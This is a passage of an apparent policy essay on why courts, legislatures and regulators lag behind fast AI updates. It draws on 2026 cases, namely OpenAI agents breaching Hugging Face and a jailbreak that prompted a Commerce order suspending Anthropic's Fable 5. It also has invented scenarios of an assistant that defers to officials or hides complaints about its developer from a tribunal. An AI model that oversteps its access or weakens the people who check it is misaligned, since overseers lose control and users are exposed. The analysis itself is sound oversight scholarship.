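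That comparison is slightly too favorable to the developer. Legislators had to take on a new subject partway through, because the original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 19 months later. They also chose to give companies the last two years to prepare, which was a useful delay. Most of the 63 months is therefore an example of the pacing problem, the lag between law and technology, and the Commission will not have to repeat it for each case. Only its enforcement cases can show how long the Commission needs to stop one bad update.

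### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The timing of each stage of the response is unusually well documented, though the breach was an act by AI systems and not a change in their values. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

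| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous step | Days since the breach began |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breach begins | 11 July | – | 0 |
| The breach ends | 13 July | 2 | 2 |
| Hugging Face discloses it | 16 July | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 4 | 9 |
| OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, publish reports | 26 August | 37 | 46 |
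| A US senator opens an inquiry | 5–11 September | 10–16 | 56–62 |
| A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirms an inquiry into AI companies | 30 September | 19–25 | 81 |

The victim in this case noticed the attack quickly because it was a technology company that could see attacks on its own systems. Four days later, OpenAI worked out who was responsible and moved to contain the agents. The practical remedy therefore came on about the ninth day, from OpenAI, which had caused the harm.

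Senator Josh Hawley did not open an inquiry, reported in Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), until more than seven weeks after the breach ended, and opening an inquiry only begins the deliberation. The FTC's inquiry may not be a response to the breach, because it was already under way before OpenAI disclosed the incident, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). The 81 days in the table measure how long the public waited for official confirmation of the FTC's inquiry, not how fast the FTC reacted.

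### An order that took effect within hours

The US Department of Commerce had acted much faster the month before. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, while Mythos 5, for a small group of approved defenders, had fewer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone, within hours according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

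| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 0 | Commerce issues the order, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 18 June | 6 | Four members of the House of Representatives question its legal basis |
| 23 June | 11 | A customer sues |
| 26 June | 14 | Commerce allows selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | 18 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
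| 1 July | 19 | Anthropic restores access |

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the dates of the release, the partial approval and the restoration. Accounts of the shutdown's length differ by a day, depending on whether they count to when the order was lifted or when the models returned. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a nineteen-day shutdown.

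The department cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows officials to tell a particular company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for certain exports because of an unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will get them. The letter binds the company immediately, and Rozenshtein explains that it spares officials the delay of publishing a proposed rule and inviting comments.

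Using these powers to cut off an AI model was new. Mayer Brown notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department's own export bureau had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the regulation concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order applied to foreigners from anywhere. Rozenshtein, however, found the legal framework plausible on its face. He thought it fitted best as a control on the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer types a question.

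No court is known to have ruled on the order before it ended. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. The department lifted the controls seven days later. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported that Legion had dropped its claims by 7 July.

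Congress did even less. On 18 June four members of Congress sent the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, a letter containing twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other companies' models had the same ability, whether anyone had invited Anthropic to fix the problem first, and who would decide when the models could return. A slower procedure would have settled these questions before the order took effect. The members requested answers by 26 June, day 14 of the shutdown, but their letter could not suspend the order.

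### Was the speed worth it?

Whether the government was right to hurry depends on how dangerous the fault was. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said the jailbreak made the model work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. If so, a public consultation would have given attackers weeks to use the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor vulnerabilities. It later reported that every model it tested, including several of its own older ones, could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the order's secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge between the two accounts.

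The company said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The department instead used "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had", according to *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece in Transformer.

During the shutdown, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks certain requests. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and sends them to an older model. Adding the classifier was a value change, since it altered what Fable 5 would refuse for every user. A company and an executive department agreed on it in private before any legislature, court or user could examine it.

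Organisations already close to the government did best out of the episode. Selected US organisations got Mythos 5 back five days before the public got Fable 5. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access under the government's arrangements, with no published criteria for choosing them. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. In the letter lifting the controls, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Those commitments remain undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell what would break them.

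### Why speed favours executives

In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman offers a general explanation for cases like this one. He argues that in the traditional separation of powers, legislators make general rules for the future, judges look back at what has already happened, and executives deal with the present. This arrangement works as long as the future resembles the present closely enough for a general rule to fit when it is applied.

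Scheuerman (2024), in *Time and the Separation of Powers*, writes that social acceleration, the quickening of technological, economic and social change, "throws a wrench" into the finely tuned "clockwork" of the separated powers. Statutes go out of date sooner. Legislators respond by writing vague laws and leaving officials to fill them in, or by standing aside while the executive handles each emergency. Judges reviewing a decision months later often hesitate to second-guess someone who had to make it overnight. Power moves to the executive even if nobody sets out to seize it. He thinks democracies should resist this shift, partly by strengthening the ability of citizens and legislatures to deliberate.

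The June order fits this account well. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had urged the country to activate its "slow and rickety policy apparatus" two days before the order arrived. The order came from a department that could use its power by sending a letter.

But executives aren't always fast. When the same department makes an ordinary regulation, it has to publish a draft and consider comments, which can take many months. It could send an "is informed" letter within days because existing export law let it skip those steps, though Congress could reverse that. The department was also slower to undo its decision than to make it. It took 18 days to review a report that it had acted on in perhaps one day, if the think tank CEPA is right that Fable 5 was offline within 24 hours of the complaint.

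### The advantage of acting first

*The Presidential Power of Unilateral Action* (Moe and Howell, 1999) argues that the US Constitution leaves the limits of presidential power unclear and that presidents exploit the uncertainty by acting alone. A president who acts before the other branches gains an advantage, because the new policy stands unless his opponents reverse it. Congress has hundreds of members with different interests, and a bill to reverse the policy must survive committees, two chambers and his veto. Courts have to wait for someone to bring a case, and then rely on the executive to obey the ruling.

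The order of moves can determine which policy survives, as an invented example shows. A legislature has 100 members whose preferred policies run evenly from 1 to 100, and each member backs whichever option is closer to their own preference. Current policy stands at 50, and the president wants 80. If he needs a new law, he loses, because only the 35 members above 65 would support the change. If he can make the change by order, his opponents need a law to reverse it and a two-thirds majority, 67 votes, to override his veto. The 64 members below 65 would vote to go back, which leaves them three short. The president can therefore keep the change in place with 35 supporters, although they are too few to pass it as a law. The example ignores compromises, which real legislatures can pass.

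A developer that controls retraining has some of the same advantage. It can release an update without anyone's consent, and the new behaviour becomes normal. Anyone who objects must then find out what changed and persuade a regulator, a court or a legislature to act. Meanwhile, some businesses will adapt their products to the new version and oppose going back. The developer also knows more about the model than its critics do.

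A developer has more freedom to act than a president, because a company may generally do whatever the law doesn't forbid, while a president has to point to some legal authority for his order. But a developer can't veto legislation, so in the imaginary legislature, 51 votes and a willing president would be enough to bind it. Users can also leave for a competitor, but only if they notice the change and mind it enough.

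The June shutdown shows the limits of the advantage a developer gets from acting first. Anthropic released the models on 9 June. Three days later Commerce acted, and Anthropic and its customers had to try to reverse the shutdown. Acting first helped the company against bodies that must deliberate, but not against an official who could act alone. If this pattern held more widely, the conduct of widely used AI systems would come to depend on bargains that a few companies and the executive made before anyone else had a say. One episode that lasted less than three weeks is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion, but the new classifier did come about through such a bargain.

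### Losing the officials who object

Officials, like legislatures and courts, can restrain a hasty executive, because they have to carry out its orders and some of them object. In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, the law professor Michael Livermore argues that liberal democracy depends on this resistance. Officials argue with their superiors, demand reasons and "slow walk" decisions they oppose. In the usual theory of organisations, such behaviour is a failure, because subordinates should do what the person in charge wants. Livermore thinks even an elected government should meet some resistance from its own staff.

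Staff can check an order almost immediately. If a minister tells a caseworker to reject a class of disability claims, the caseworker knows about the order as soon as it arrives. She can ask for its legal basis without needing legal standing, and she can refuse before any claimant loses money. If the ministry replaces a thousand caseworkers with an AI system, one person can put the same policy into effect by changing the system's instructions. Courts and legislators remain as slow as before, but they now have to catch mistakes that staff used to stop.

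Livermore starts with Albania, whose government has announced that an AI system will choose the winners of all public contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. He thinks this may be defensible, since corruption in Albanian procurement is a recognised problem and picking the best bid looks mostly technical. But he worries about a government in which nobody is left to disagree, which he calls "algoarchy" to distinguish it from systems in which algorithms support institutions that people still run. He does not think keeping a human in the loop is enough if that human is one of many isolated workers clicking "approve".

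A difficulty with the argument, which Livermore partly concedes, is that friction protects bad practices as well as good ones. In criminal cases, a defendant's sentence can depend on which judge he gets, and more consistent decisions would be a gain. Officials can deliberately delay reforms that voters chose as well as cruel orders. Livermore doesn't count how often each happens, and doing so would be hard.

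He also assumes that an algorithm will always obey, which is not quite true of current AI systems. Lawfare reports that in the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over how the government could use Claude, the government argued in court that undisclosed limits built into Anthropic's products to reflect the company's view of morality could endanger soldiers and civilians. A model that refuses an order adds friction. But copies of a model refuse or comply together, unlike officials, who each decide for themselves, and whoever controls the model can change all the copies' answers at once.

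### Courts and legislatures that hurry

The same dispute provides the best evidence that courts can sometimes act in time. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that on 26 March Judge Rita Lin paused the government's plan to cut all ties with the company while the case continued. Her order came at most 25 days after the suit, though she put it on hold for seven days so that the government could appeal. A federal judge in California, possibly Lin, later ruled that the designation had been retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. That finding concerned the Defense Department and does not show that Commerce had the same motive in June.

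The court could move quickly because it first had to decide only whether to grant a preliminary injunction. For that, a US judge mainly asks whether the plaintiff is likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm while waiting for the full decision. It also helped that Anthropic knew exactly what the government had done, could claim that billions of dollars were at stake and could afford good lawyers. Someone whose assistant has become slightly more deferential to officials has none of these advantages.

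Even that pace would have been too slow in June. If Legion had won its case in 25 days, the ruling would have come on day 36, more than two weeks after the models returned. If it had sued on the day of the order, the ruling would still have come a week too late. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days or even hours, so one might have come in time. Anthropic had the most to lose from the shutdown and the clearest standing to ask for a restraining order, but it chose to comply and negotiate.

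Legislatures can also act quickly. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act and the president signed it within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. European legislators took about eight months to amend the AI Act, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to the amendment's entry into force on 27 July 2026. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had been due to start six days later, and the amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The American law gave the executive wider powers of surveillance and the European one gave companies more time before a check began, so neither slowed down a fast-moving actor. This is consistent with Scheuerman's argument, but expanding executive power doesn't guarantee speed. The bill on remote access, which would give the Commerce Department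 more power, was still pending at the end of June, five months after the House passed it. An imminent deadline or a national emergency seems to explain the quick cases better than the content of the laws does.

Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, disputes the idea that politics is falling behind a faster world. He finds no necessary link between how fast something moves and how well a state can steer it. Governments regulate some fast investment decisions effectively but have struggled with climate change and ageing populations, which develop over decades. He thinks theorists of acceleration also underrate how much control politicians have over timing. A mayor, for example, may promise the public an immediate response while quietly consulting for weeks. Saward treats how fast or slow a democracy should be as a matter of design. Designers can require committees to examine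 a bill away from outside pressure, build in formal pauses for public comment, or run pilot projects before a final vote. He warns against coping with speed just by consulting fewer people, since at some point a minimal democracy becomes a sham.

The evidence of 2026 supports part of his case. The US government could steer a very fast industry when it wanted to, and the law determined which official could do so and how little he had to explain. A different law could have required Commerce to give reasons within a week, or made its order lapse unless a court confirmed it. But most of Saward's devices slow down decisions that public bodies make. If a parliament added three committee stages and a referendum to its own procedures, a developer could still update its assistant overnight. A pause would affect the developer only if it applied to the update itself.

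## When does a difference in speed defeat a check?

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people and learning machines "operate on two distinct time scales", and that this is one of the main dangers of using such machines. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and people's criticism of it may then take effect only "long after it is relevant". Even with a reliable way to stop the machine, people may react too slowly to prevent harm. Wiener therefore rejected the belief, common at the time, that people can interfere with a machine whenever they like because they built it.

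Wiener also distinguished between having the power to stop a machine and knowing when to stop it. A patient with locomotor ataxia has healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand, because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, someone with an off switch cannot tell when to use it if she has no information about what the machine is doing.

His argument needs some adjustment before it applies to AI companies. He was writing about a machine in operation, which does not wait for its overseer to catch up. A value change begins with people at a company, who could wait if they chose to or if someone made them. For a slow check on such a company to fail, four things have to be true:

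1. The change takes effect at once.
2. The check acts later.
3. The harm in between is large, or nobody can undo it.
4. No standing rule already forbids the change.

If all four hold, the check cannot prevent the harm, but it may still punish the developer, compensate the victims or stop a similar change next year. Lateness defeats a check completely only when its decision can no longer affect anything the check was meant to protect.

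### How soon does the harm begin?

Developers can release a change within hours or days, but any harm it causes may come much later. Suppose an update makes an assistant give bad advice about witnessing a will. A user who follows the advice has an invalid will, but nobody loses anything until she dies, perhaps thirty years later. A ruling that took three years could still come in time if someone then told her to sign again.

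The secretary of the tenants' association, whose assistant has become too deferential to officials, has much less time. She may email the members' names to the town official within minutes of reading the assistant's answer. If she uses an agent that sends email for her, the harm may immediately follow the bad decision.

### Why does the check come late?

Checks often come late because nobody has the evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists what a reviewer needs for real control: usable evidence, enough time to study it, the authority to step in, and a way to change the result. The tribunal in the tenants' case has the authority and a way to change the result from the first day, but it can't use either until someone brings it evidence.

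The faulty update does harm in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, so an auditor who picks conversations at random would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one (0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05). She would also have to recognise the fault, and a polite answer about a membership list may not look faulty. An auditor who already suspected the assistant of deferring to officials could write fifty letters from imaginary officials and probably find the fault in an afternoon.

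*The Moral Check* overgeneralises when it claims that models have gone through several generations by the time anyone formally identifies a failure. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy in GPT-4o within about three days. The claim may be true of outside bodies that have to find a fault without the company's data.

### How much harm builds up?

At 10,000 harmful conversations a day, the total depends on what ends the fault.

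| What ends the fault | Day | Harmful conversations by then |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notices it and changes the system prompt | 3 | 30,000 |
| The next update happens to remove it | 14 | 140,000 |
| The tribunal rules, after every update so far has kept the fault | 180 | 1,800,000 |

By day 180, the version in the complaint has been out of use for 166 days. If the first of the twelve later updates removed the fault, the harm ended on day 14 and the ruling prevents none. If all twelve kept the fault, the ruling prevents 10,000 harmful conversations a day from then on. A tribunal that looks only at the version in the complaint cannot tell which happened.

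The amount of harm per day matters as much as the number of days, because the total is one multiplied by the other. At 100 million conversations a day, a fault that does harm in 1 of every million would do harm in 18,000 conversations over 180 days, fewer than the original fault reaches in two days. This total doesn't measure severity, since giving a list of tenants' names to the wrong person and overpraising someone's poem would each add one to it.

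### Can anyone undo it?

A developer can restore the earlier version of a model exactly. This changes the model's next answer, but the town official still has the names. Wiener warned that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

Courts face a similar difficulty when someone appeals against an order that is about to take effect. In *Nken v. Holder*, Chief Justice John Roberts (2009) wrote that if a court takes the time it needs, its decision may "come too late" for the person who asked for it. Jean Marc Nken, who said he would face persecution in Cameroon, wanted to stay in the United States until the court had decided his case. To decide whether to delay an order, judges look mainly at the person's chance of winning and the risk of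 irreparable injury, but they also weigh injury to others and the public interest. Roberts wrote that deportation alone does not count as irreparable injury, because a person who wins from abroad can return and recover his former status.

American law had come to depend on being able to bring back people who were wrongly deported. Before 1996, courts could not review a deportation once the person had left the country, so an appeal usually suspended deportation automatically. Congress then ended the automatic suspension and allowed courts to continue reviewing cases after people had left. In effect, it replaced delaying deportation with correcting mistakes afterward. But the encyclopedia article *Nken v. Holder* reports that in 2012, three years after the ruling in that case, the government admitted to the Supreme Court that it had overstated how reliably it brought back people it had wrongly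 deported.

The admission suggests a stricter test of reversibility, under which a harm counts as reversible only if someone actually repairs it. Suppose an assistant's wrong advice costs a woman £400 in benefits. Paying her back would be easy in principle, but if the developer deletes conversations after 30 days and the ruling comes on day 180, nobody may be able to find her.

### What if a rule already forbids the change?

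In the tenants' case, a clear rule forbids deferring to officials, but the harm happens anyway. A rule prevents a change only if the developer obeys it or if some mechanism enforces it without waiting for a ruling. The fourth premise should therefore be that no rule prevents the change, even if one forbids it.

Penalties can persuade a developer to obey, but a slow tribunal has to impose larger ones. Suppose that deferring to officials wins the developer government business worth $20,000 a day. If the tribunal takes 180 days to rule, the developer gains $3.6 million in that time. If it expects a one-in-four chance that anyone will bring a case and win, the fine has to exceed $14.4 million to make the change unprofitable. If the tribunal took 18 days, a fine of just over $1.44 million would be enough.

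Accidents are harder to deter. A developer that fears a large fine may test its updates more carefully, but it cannot choose to avoid a fault it does not know about.

Some technical restrictions work without any ruling. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of an AI system that can read a database but has no permission to write to it. Even if an update made the system much too compliant, it still could not alter the records directly. But it could pass on what it had read, so this restriction would protect the accuracy of the tenants' membership list but not its secrecy.

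### Correcting a fault that has already changed

A late ruling can itself do harm, because the fault may have shrunk or reversed since it was measured. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose owner runs it at maximum output until he goes bankrupt, learning too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Old information can also make someone overcorrect. The following arithmetic illustrates this but does not model any real institution.

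Let x measure how far the assistant's deference departs from the right level. At 1 it is too deferential to officials, at 0 it is right, and at −1 it is too suspicious of them. With each update, a reviewer orders a correction equal to some fraction k of the fault. If she measures the current version, k = 1 removes the whole fault in one step. But suppose her measurement always comes from the version before:

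x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

If the first two versions are both at 1, the assistant then changes as follows.

| Version | k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.13 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |

With k = 1, the reviewer brings the assistant to the right level, 0, at version 2. But she is still reading the report on version 1, so she orders another full correction and pushes the assistant to −1. The assistant then swings between the two faults forever, repeating the cycle every six versions. With k = 0.5 it overshoots and then settles, and with k = 0.25 it approaches 0 without crossing it. If k is greater than 1, the swings grow.

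The longer the delay, the smaller each correction has to be. When the tribunal rules on day 180, its evidence is twelve versions old. If a reviewer always worked with evidence that old, each correction would have to be less than about an eighth of the measured fault for the swings to die away.

A tribunal that rules only once can overcorrect only once, but even one overcorrection could hurt people. Suppose an update in the third month had already fixed the deference. If the developer then obeyed an order to make its assistant less deferential, the assistant might become suspicious of any letter from a town hall, and advise a user who pasted in a genuine evacuation notice to demand its legal basis. An order to restore the version from six months ago would be worse in a different way, because it would discard everything useful in the later updates, including any security repairs.

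The tribunal can avoid most of this by ordering a result. It could require the assistant to tell users to ask for the legal basis whenever an official demands private information about other people. The developer would then have to test the version in use and change it only as much as necessary. This would add some days to the case, because the tribunal would need its own new test to know whether the developer had complied.

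### If a model can change in a day, so can the repair

Developers can use the same speed to undo their mistakes, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o in about 24 hours. A developer can replace a model on its own servers for all its users, whereas a carmaker that discovers faulty brakes has to get every car back to a garage.

This objection is right for small, reversible faults, and it is a good reason not to treat every quick update as a threat. But quick retraining shortens only the last stage of the response. If a developer took one day to comply instead of ten, a 180-day delay would fall to 171 days. The developer also has to want the repair, as OpenAI did. A developer that profited from a change would have reason to contest every step.

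Speed can even help a developer escape a ruling. The developer could switch the deference off on the day someone sued, ask the court to dismiss the case because the fault no longer existed, and switch the deference back on the following month.

### Ruling on a practice instead of a version

American courts have a rule against that manoeuvre. A federal court must dismiss a case as moot when a ruling would no longer make a difference to the parties. In *Federal Bureau of Investigation et al. v. Fikre* (2024), Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, claimed that the government had put him on its No Fly List partly because of his religion. The government took him off the list in May 2016, after he had sued, and argued that the case was moot. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A defendant who stops the disputed conduct has a "formidable burden" to prove that it cannot reasonably be expected to resume.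 Otherwise it could stop when sued, win dismissal, start again and repeat this until it got what it wanted. The rule applies to companies as well as governments.

Judges can also decide disputes over things that never last long enough for a full appeal. FindLaw's *The Mootness Doctrine* gives the example of pregnancy, which lasts about 266 days, usually less than the appeal process. For that reason, when the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in 1973, it refused to treat the case as moot. It has since overruled its decision on the abortion right.

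*Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016) is closer to the tribunal's position. Kingdomware, a small business owned by a disabled veteran, complained that the Department of Veterans Affairs had ignored a legal preference for such firms when it bought an emergency notification service. The winning company finished the work in May 2013, three years before the Supreme Court ruled, and by then no court could reopen the contract. The justices decided the case anyway, because the dispute could arise again and contracts of this kind end too soon for judicial review. They considered even two years too short. The government had agreed that the case was not moot in the Department of Justice's *Supplemental Brief for the United States* (2015). The ruling required Veterans Affairs to apply the preference in all its contracting decisions.

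By analogy, a tribunal could rule on a developer's practice of making its assistant defer to officials, whichever version was in use. Later complainants could rely on that ruling without arguing the question again, so a check that comes too late for one update may still be useful for later ones.

This would work best for deliberate and repeated changes. The department had published its view that the preference did not cover these purchases, so Kingdomware could challenge a known policy. An accidental fault does not result from a policy, and the next accident may cause a different fault. Kingdomware also expected to compete for more contracts, whereas a user of the assistant would meet the fault only about once in 1,000 days and might struggle to show that it was likely to affect her again. If the fault had disappeared for good on day 14, a US federal court would probably have to dismiss a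 suit that asked only for an order to stop it, although a claim for compensation could continue.

The first complainant may also gain little from winning. Kingdomware did not get the contract it had sued over, and Fikre waited nearly eight years after he was taken off the list for a ruling that only allowed his case to continue.

### When a slow response is good enough

Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that safeguards may be adequate even when the typical interval between important changes to an AI system is shorter than the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. Existing restrictions may already cover the change, or the developer may postpone it until the response is ready.

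They are right, and counting updates is not enough to show that a check has failed. No court needed to keep up when OpenAI adjusted the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant thirteen days after launching it. But someone has to establish in each case that a restriction covers the change or that the developer will wait, and neither is true in the tenants' case. Sienicki and Sienicki think repeated lag becomes concerning when developers release consequential changes before anyone can assess or constrain their effects. They leave open how often this happens, and outsiders would find it hard to measure because companies publish the dates of their updates but seldom what their reviewers knew at the time.

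A fast check can also miss something that a slow one would catch. Wiener thought trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. Suppose a quick reviewer compares each update with the one before and objects only if deference has risen by more than 5%. If a developer releases 26 updates in a year and each raises deference by 2%, the reviewer never objects, but deference rises by two thirds over the year. A judge who compared this year's assistant with last year's would notice the change.

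### Harmless, costly and fatal delays

The damage from a late ruling depends mainly on whether anyone can and will undo the harm, how many people it affects before the ruling, and whether the change weakens the people who are supposed to correct it. The cases below are invented.

| Change | Can anyone undo the harm? | Scale | Does it weaken the checker? | Effect of a late ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
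| The assistant becomes curt | There is little to undo | Every user, trivially | No | Harmless |
| It gives the wrong deadline for claiming a housing benefit | Yes, if the office accepts late claims | Thousands of claimants | No | Costly |
| It helps officials obtain tenants' names | No, once an official has them | 10,000 conversations a day | No | Fatal for those already exposed, costly for everyone else |
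| On election day it gives voters the wrong closing time for the polls | Only by holding a new vote | Perhaps enough voters to change the result | Possibly, if the winner appoints the judges | Fatal |
| It sorts complaints for the tribunal and stops passing on those about its own developer | Only if someone finds the missing complaints | One office at first | Yes | Fatal |

Some of these judgements depend on details. If the benefits office paid late claims with interest, the wrong deadline would do little lasting harm, except to a family that had lost its home in the meantime. Elections are rarely rerun, and even if a court ordered a rerun, people would be voting in different circumstances.

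The sorting assistant affects the fewest people at first, but could do the most damage. The tribunal's 180 days begin when it receives a complaint, and it no longer receives complaints about this developer. Any other fault in the developer's products now lasts until the developer chooses to fix it or an update happens to remove it. A fault that causes 10,000 harmful conversations a day would cause 3.65 million in a year. The developer has no reason to expect a case, so the threat of a fine no longer deters it.

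Most changes that weaken a checker would be less complete. A developer might withdraw the access that outside researchers use for testing, or an assistant might gently discourage its users from complaining. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently end human control, because people may keep real decision rights, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The tribunal could still regain control if its clerks read a random sample of the complaints before the assistant sorted them. If it had dismissed the clerks, someone would have to notice that complaints about one company had stopped before the tribunal could act.

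## Can review before a change takes effect restore the time a check needs?

A tribunal that needs 180 days to rule can still prevent harm if the update has to wait for the ruling. Review before a measure takes effect, which lawyers call ex ante review, gives the reviewer time only if it has suspensive effect, meaning that the measure cannot take effect while the review is pending. Without that rule, a regulator who receives an update on Monday has little time to act before it goes live on Tuesday.

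### The French Constitutional Council

Once the French Parliament has passed a law, the president has 15 days to sign it into law. During that time, Article 61 of the constitution allows the president, the prime minister, the head of either chamber, 60 deputies or 60 senators to refer it to the Constitutional Council. A referral suspends the 15 days. The Council then has one month to rule, or eight days if the government declares the matter urgent, and the president cannot sign any provision that the Council finds unconstitutional. The president can sign a law without this wait if nobody refers it. But the National Assembly has 577 deputies, so an opposition far too small to defeat a bill can still have it examined.

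A similar rule for AI might require a developer to deposit each finished update with a public body two weeks before release, along with a plain description of the changes. A regulator, a consumer association or a group of legislators could refer the update for review within those two weeks, and the developer would then wait up to a month for a decision. In the tenants' case, a national tenants' federation might refer the update that defers to officials. But it would have to know about the deference, and the developer might have missed this side effect and left it out of the description. The federation would need to try the new version itself.

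The Council has an easier job than an AI reviewer would, because it rules on a finished text. It can also strike out one article and let the rest go ahead. OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes that each looked beneficial, and a reviewer might have had to accept or refuse the whole update. Even for laws, France no longer relies only on review before a law takes effect. Since 2010, parties to a court case have been able to challenge a law already in force, which helps with faults that appear only in practice.

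### Approving changes before anyone makes them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of future changes to a medical device at once. Ordinarily, the maker of a device, such as software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke, needs a new clearance or approval for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its software every few months might have to keep reapplying.

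In December 2022 Congress gave such companies another option, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan are subject to the ordinary rules.

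Under a plan for value changes, a developer could adjust the tone and length of its assistant's replies whenever it liked, as long as every version passed certain tests. One test might use 500 letters in which officials ask for private information, and require the assistant to suggest asking for the legal basis of the request in at least 95% of cases. A version that passed could be released the same day, but one that scored 80% would need a full review, even if the developer had only meant to make the assistant more polite. The reviewer would have to keep the letters secret, because otherwise the developer could train the assistant to pass.

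This suits frequent updates far better than waiting a month for each one, but it depends on knowing beforehand what to measure. A patient either had a stroke or did not, so the FDA can check how often the software was right. People disagree about how deferential an assistant should be, so somebody would have to settle that before writing the test. In April 2025 OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy, so a plan based on its tests at the time would probably have allowed the GPT-4o update.

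### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, the US government took a step towards reviewing AI models before their release, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order concerns models with advanced skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

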